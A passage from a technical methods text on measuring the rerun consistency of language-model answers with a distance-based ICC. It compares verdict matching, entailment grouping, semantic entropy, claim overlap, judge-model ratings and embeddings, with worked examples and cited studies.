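Dalla Pria and colleagues removed stopwords, which are common words such as "the", "of" and "is". Researchers often drop them because they reveal little about a text's subject. The standard English lists in the Python packages NLTK and scikit-learn also contain "no" and "not". Dalla Pria and colleagues do not name their list, so we can't tell whether they removed these two words, but a standard list probably would have included them.

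For the question about H5N1 and breastfeeding, "The virus does pass into breast milk" and "The virus does not pass into breast milk" would both become "virus pass breast milk". The distance between them would then be zero with any embedding model. Such contradictions would add nothing to the within-prompt distance, so the index would be too high.

Dalla Pria and colleagues repeated their analysis without removing any words. GPT-5's reproducibility still exceeded its repeatability in most set-ups. This check cannot show whether removing "not" hid contradictions, because the word has little effect on the embeddings even when it is left in.

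Before relying on the index, researchers can test their pipeline on real reruns. They would pick pairs of answers to the same prompt, have someone who cannot see the distances label each pair as agreeing or disagreeing, and compare the two groups' distances. The texts should go through the same stopword list and input limit as in the main study. Real reruns are a better test than invented examples. When Frias adjusted the safety check for word overlap, its accuracy was 75% on one set of invented examples but only 53% on another, written in a separate session.

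## Distances that compare answers by verdict, entailment or a judge model

The coin-flip model had an index of 0.97 because the embedding barely separated opposite verdicts. Since the dbICC accepts any distance, a researcher can compare the verdicts directly. A program or a second language model extracts the verdict from each answer, and the distance between two answers is 0 if their verdicts match and 1 if they differ.

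Squaring a distance of 0 or 1 does not change it, so $\mathrm{MSD}_w$ is the share of rerun pairs with different verdicts, and $\mathrm{MSD}_b$ is the same share for pairs of answers to different prompts. In the coin-flip example, 25 of the 45 pairs of reruns disagree, and so do half of the pairs from different prompts. The index drops from 0.97 to 1 − 0.556/0.5 = −0.11. The population value for coin flips is 0, but the estimate is slightly lower because the example splits every prompt's verdicts exactly in half. A model that gives the same verdict on every rerun of a prompt but rephrases its explanation gets an index of 1, unless it also gives every prompt the same verdict, in which case the index is undefined.

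For yes/no answers, the index based on the 0/1 distance is the ordinary ICC. If yes is scored 1 and no is scored 0, the 0/1 distance is the absolute difference between the two scores. With three or more possible verdicts, each verdict can be represented by its own point, such as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). These points are all equally far apart, so the 0/1 distance is proportional to the Euclidean distance between them, and the index is still a share of variance.

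The index still depends on the prompts. Suppose 10% of rerun pairs disagree. If yes and no are equally common across the prompt set, the index is 0.80. If 90% of all answers are yes, answers to different prompts disagree only 18% of the time, and the index is 0.44. With open questions about names or dates, answers to different prompts almost never match, so $\mathrm{MSD}_b$ is close to 1. The index is then roughly the share of rerun pairs that agree, and it hardly depends on the mix of prompts.

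### Kappa, alpha and the choice of baseline

Researchers who study human labelling have long used coefficients of this form. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both measure how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. For categories, both equal

$$1 - \frac{\text{share of disagreeing pairs within items}}{\text{share of disagreeing pairs in a baseline}}$$

They differ from the dbICC only in which pairs form the baseline. The table is for a hypothetical case with five reruns per prompt, where answers disagree in 20% of pairs from the same prompt and 50% of pairs from different prompts.

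| Coefficient | Pairs in the baseline | 10 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dbICC | Answers to different prompts | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | All pairs of answers, including reruns of one prompt | 0.579 | 0.598 |
| Fleiss' kappa | All pairs, plus each answer paired with itself | 0.571 | 0.597 |

Reruns of one prompt agree more often than answers to different prompts, so including pairs of reruns in the baseline lowers both the baseline and the coefficient. Duplicated prompts bias the simple bootstrap in the same way. With 100 prompts, including the rerun pairs makes a negligible difference, so a study that reports kappa or alpha for reruns has in effect reported the dbICC of its verdicts.

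Alpha also works with other distances. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, computed it for several kinds of data, including crowd workers' English translations of Japanese sentences. They took the baseline from pairs of different items, so their formula is the dbICC without squaring the distances. Alpha was 0.45 with BERTScore, 0.28 with edit distance, 0.18 with BLEU and 0.17 with GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences. Edit distance ignores meaning but gave a higher value than BLEU or GLEU, so a high index is not evidence that the distance is a good one.

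Braylan and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions of distances instead of their averages. Their measure $\sigma$ is the share of within-item distances that are smaller than about 95% of the between-item distances. For the translations, $\sigma$ ranged from 0.54 for edit distance to 0.90 for BERTScore, and the four distances ranked in the order earlier research would predict. But $\sigma$ would not help with the coin flip, where it would be 1 because all the embedding distances between reruns are far below those between prompts.

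### Answers that differ only in form

A 0/1 distance needs a rule for what counts as the same answer, and a strict rule can give a misleading picture of a model. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 software requirements into logical formulas, five times each. Their self-consistency score is the share of the ten pairs of runs that agree. As they point out, this is the observed-agreement term in Fleiss' kappa, so it equals 1 − $\mathrm{MSD}_w$ for a 0/1 distance.

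Two formulas counted as equal only if they had the same structure, ignoring the choice of letters and redundant brackets. By this rule, GPT 5.2 was the least consistent model, with a score of 0.37, although it had the highest accuracy on a single attempt (83%). Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the most consistent, with a score of 0.67 and an accuracy of 81%.

The published success rates imply that both formulas were correct in 78% of GPT 5.2's pairs, so at least 41% of its pairs were two correct formulas with different structures. For Gemini, both formulas were correct in about 70% of pairs, close to its self-consistency score. The gap between the two models' self-consistency scores therefore reflects how they write formulas more than how reliably they get them right. Newcomb and Ochoa likewise found that several of GPT 5.2's differing formulas were logically equivalent. However, some requirements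 are ambiguous, so two correct formulas may not mean the same thing.

Turning the score into a dbICC requires knowing how often formulas for different requirements match. If they never matched, the index would equal the score. But the rule ignores which letters a formula uses, so "if the door opens, the alarm sounds" and "if the user logs in, the menu appears" have the same formula. If 10% of the pairs from different requirements matched, GPT 5.2's index would be 1 − 0.63/0.90 = 0.30.

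### Two-way entailment

A common rule for ordinary sentences is two-way entailment, which counts two answers as matching if each implies the other. For example, *The capital of France is Paris* matches *Paris is the capital of France*, but a sentence does not match its negation, even if their embeddings are very similar.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the grouping of repeated answers by mutual entailment, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A language model, or a smaller model trained to recognise entailment, compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one. The comparison includes the question, because an answer such as "Paris" is not a complete statement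 on its own.

Including the question complicates the dbICC, which also needs distances between answers to different prompts. Braylan and colleagues note that some distances are not defined for such pairs. A study can compare only the verdicts, so that "yes" to one question matches "yes" to another, or it can treat answers to different questions as always different. In the coin-flip example, the first convention gives an index of −0.11, and the second gives 1 − 0.556/1 = 0.44, which is the share of agreeing pairs. A study should state which convention it uses.

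Grouping also assumes that matching in meaning is transitive, so that if A matches B and B matches C, A matches C. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, notes that answers fall into separate groups only if matching is transitive and symmetric and every answer matches itself. For short answers about biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test that is not always transitive. Two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. By that test, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 June 1998", but the two full dates do not match each other. The three answers form one group if "1998" comes first, but two groups if a full date comes first.

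Using the individual comparisons without grouping avoids the dependence on order, but then two distances are 0 and the third is 1. This breaks the triangle inequality, so no Hilbert space can reproduce the distances. Once a researcher has fixed the groups, a Hilbert space can reproduce the 0/1 distance between them, whatever the quality of the grouping.

Strict two-way entailment has the opposite weakness. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it separated answers that gave only the year of a television launch from those that gave the full date, which overstated the model's uncertainty. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi tested this in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), using 1,000 pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29, which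 would make a consistent model look inconsistent. A sentence embedding made the opposite error, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the key fact.

For very short answers, entailment may not be worth using. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compared it with exact matching of tidied-up text as a way to detect wrong answers from disagreement, using two sets of trivia and search questions. Switching to entailment reduced the AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method based on agreement. (The AUROC is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one.) The test used a single small entailment model, and a better one might do well.

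### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues use the groups to find questions on which a model gives arbitrary answers. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If a share $p_k$ of a prompt's answers falls into group $k$, the semantic entropy of the prompt is

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Their main version weights answers by the model's token probabilities. A simpler version, which works with any chatbot, counts the answers in each group. The share of disagreeing pairs, which is a prompt's contribution to $\mathrm{MSD}_w$, depends on the same counts.

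| Ten reruns | Disagreeing pairs | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0% | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 20% | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 56% | 0.69 |
| All different | 100% | 2.30 |

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. Like the dbICC, semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes every time.

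Unlike the dbICC, semantic entropy has no between-prompt baseline, so it cannot be used to detect generic answers, such as the same refusal to every question. The dbICC cannot be used to identify individual questions that a model answers inconsistently, so the counterpart of semantic entropy for that purpose is each prompt's within-prompt distance.

With few reruns, the share of disagreeing pairs is an unbiased estimate, while semantic entropy calculated from counts is not. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that this entropy estimate is usually too low at ordinary sample sizes, because some possible meanings never appear in the sample. If a model has ten equally likely answers, the true entropy is 2.30, but the average estimate from ten reruns is only about 1.77. The expected share of disagreeing pairs equals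 the true value, 90%, for any number of reruns from two up. McCabe and colleagues reduce the error in entropy by estimating the number of unseen meanings, much as ecologists estimate the number of unseen species.

Liu prefers entropy to variance because a set of meanings has no obvious mean, but variance can also be calculated from the distances between answers, without a mean.

### Long answers with many claims

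Two-way entailment works poorly for long answers. Two essays on the same subject rarely imply each other in full, so every rerun becomes its own group and the index is 0, however similar the essays are.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore split long answers into claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy of these answers, with the original claim included. This score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were true. The main source of error was questions that missed the point of the claim.

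This procedure tests the claims in one text and does not give a distance between two texts. Farquhar and colleagues chose it because regenerated sentences often covered different topics, such as family in one version and profession in another. Researchers who compare reruns have to decide whether such differences count as inconsistency.

One possible distance uses the claims directly. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of claims in two answers, with claims of the same meaning counted as one, and let

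$$d(A,B)^2 = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This is the Jaccard distance, used here as a squared distance. If the matching of claims is transitive, it has negative type, so the index is a share of variance. Suppose two answers contain 20 claims each and differ only in the recommended dose. They share 19 of 21 distinct claims, so the squared distance is 2/21, or 0.095. In the earlier calculation with averaged sentence embeddings, one contradiction among 20 sentences gave only 0.0001.

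Omissions still count for more than contradictions. If the second answer repeats 10 of the 20 claims and leaves out the rest, the squared distance is 0.5, although the two answers do not conflict. Counting only contradictions would correct this, but that distance would not work in the dbICC. Answers to unrelated questions, such as one about measles and one about mortgages, do not contradict each other, so $\mathrm{MSD}_b$ would be close to zero and the index would be meaningless. The share of rerun pairs that contain a contradiction is better reported separately.

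More recent work on longer outputs often compares whole texts. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) found that correct outputs tend to be closer to the other reruns than incorrect ones are, across question answering, summaries and database queries. This seems to conflict with the medical study by Shyr and colleagues, where repeatability was mostly unrelated to accuracy. But part of the link between closeness and correctness may come from the method. For questions and summaries, an output can count as correct if it shares enough wording with a reference text, and the study's main similarity measure also compares wording, so two outputs that both resemble the reference will tend to resemble each other.

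### A judge model's rating as a distance

A judge model can apply criteria that are hard to program. For example, a researcher might prompt it to rate from 0 to 10 how differently two answers would lead a patient to act. It could then ignore rewording and give the maximum rating when one answer reverses the other's dose instruction. The rating can serve as $d$, but it isn't guaranteed to have the properties of a distance.

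A judge model's rating may depend on which answer comes first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, even though the researcher randomised the order. It was judging quality, so the effect may differ in size for ratings of difference. Averaging the ratings from both orders makes the distance symmetric. Identical texts should get a distance of 0 without being sent to the judge.

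Repeated ratings of the same pair also vary. If a rating is the true distance $\delta$ plus an independent error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, its expected square is $\delta^2 + \sigma^2$. Like the random reference numbers in the section on distances, the error adds the same amount to both mean squared distances and lowers the index. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, like the quality scores in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, and reruns differ by 1 point. If answers to different prompts differ by 10 points, the index drops only from 0.990 to 0.986. If the prompts are closely matched and their answers differ by 2 points, it drops from 0.75 to 0.69.

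Multiplying two independent ratings of each pair, instead of squaring one, removes the extra term, because the errors average out. This fails for distances near zero, where errors can only raise the rating. Setting the temperature to 0 also helps only partly: in the same study, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts that differed from its majority verdict was about 14% at the default temperature and 8% at temperature 0.

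A judge that only says "same" or "different" makes errors that researchers can correct more directly. Liu models its verdict as random: it says "same" with probability $p$ when two texts match and $q$ when they do not. If the true share of matching pairs is $S$, the judge reports

$$pS + q(1-S)$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.10$, a perfectly consistent model appears to agree with itself in 95% of pairs, and a model that chooses between two answers by coin flip appears to agree with itself in 52.5% instead of 50%. A researcher who estimates $p$ and $q$ from pairs labelled by people can solve for $S$. The correction assumes that the errors are equally common for all prompts, which may not hold when some prompts get long or technical answers.

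A judge's ratings are not guaranteed to satisfy the Hilbert-space condition, so the index may not be a share of variance. The judge's verdict can also depend on how its instructions are worded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two prompts with the same meaning led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases.

### Choosing a distance

The compute a distance needs depends mainly on whether a model has to read each answer or each pair of answers. *HEDGE* (2025) points out that an entailment model must run on every pair, so it needs much more compute than an embedding model.

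For 100 prompts with five reruns each, checking entailment in both directions takes 2,000 runs of the entailment model for the pairs within prompts and 247,500 for the pairs between them. If answers to different questions count as different by definition, the between-prompt pairs need no runs. Otherwise, a random sample of those pairs is enough. With 2,000 sampled pairs and a 0/1 distance, sampling adds a standard error of at most about 0.011 to $\mathrm{MSD}_b$.

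| Distance | Two answers are the same if | Model runs for 500 answers | Typical error | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted verdict, 0/1 | The verdicts match | 500 or none | Ignores the reasons and the size of a difference | Yes |
| Entailment groups, 0/1 | Each implies the other | Up to 2,000 within prompts | Separates short and detailed versions | Yes, once grouped |
| Shared claims | They make the same claims | 500 to extract claims, plus comparisons | Counts omissions heavily | Yes, if matching is transitive |
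| Judge rating | The judge sees no relevant difference | 2,000 within prompts, in both orders | Noise, order effects | Not guaranteed |
| Embedding | The vectors coincide | 500 | Misses negations and numbers | Yes, with $\sqrt{1-\cos}$ |

Comparing verdicts is the best choice when each prompt calls for a decision, a name or a number, because it takes little compute and readers can check it. Numerical answers should be compared by numerical distance, since a 0/1 distance makes doses of 5 and 6 milligrams as far apart as doses of 5 and 500.

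Embeddings are more useful for long answers without a single verdict, such as travel plans, stories or letters. Nearly every pair of such answers would count as different under exact matching or two-way entailment, and splitting a story into claims misses much of what a reader would notice. Embedding distance can still be larger when a rerun moves the story to another country than when it changes a few adjectives.

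An embedding trained for the purpose may combine the advantages of both approaches. Hoche and colleagues trained one on questions paired with answers. A language model answered each question repeatedly, and a second model marked the answers as correct or incorrect. Training moved correct answers to the same question together and incorrect ones away from them. Replacing the usual comparison with this embedding improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 tests, and the embedding model runs only once per answer. Its vectors have length 1, so $\sqrt{1-\cos}$ gives a Hilbert distance. However, the training compared only answers to the same question, so the distances between answers to different questions, which determine $\mathrm{MSD}_b$, would need to be checked before using the embedding in the dbICC.
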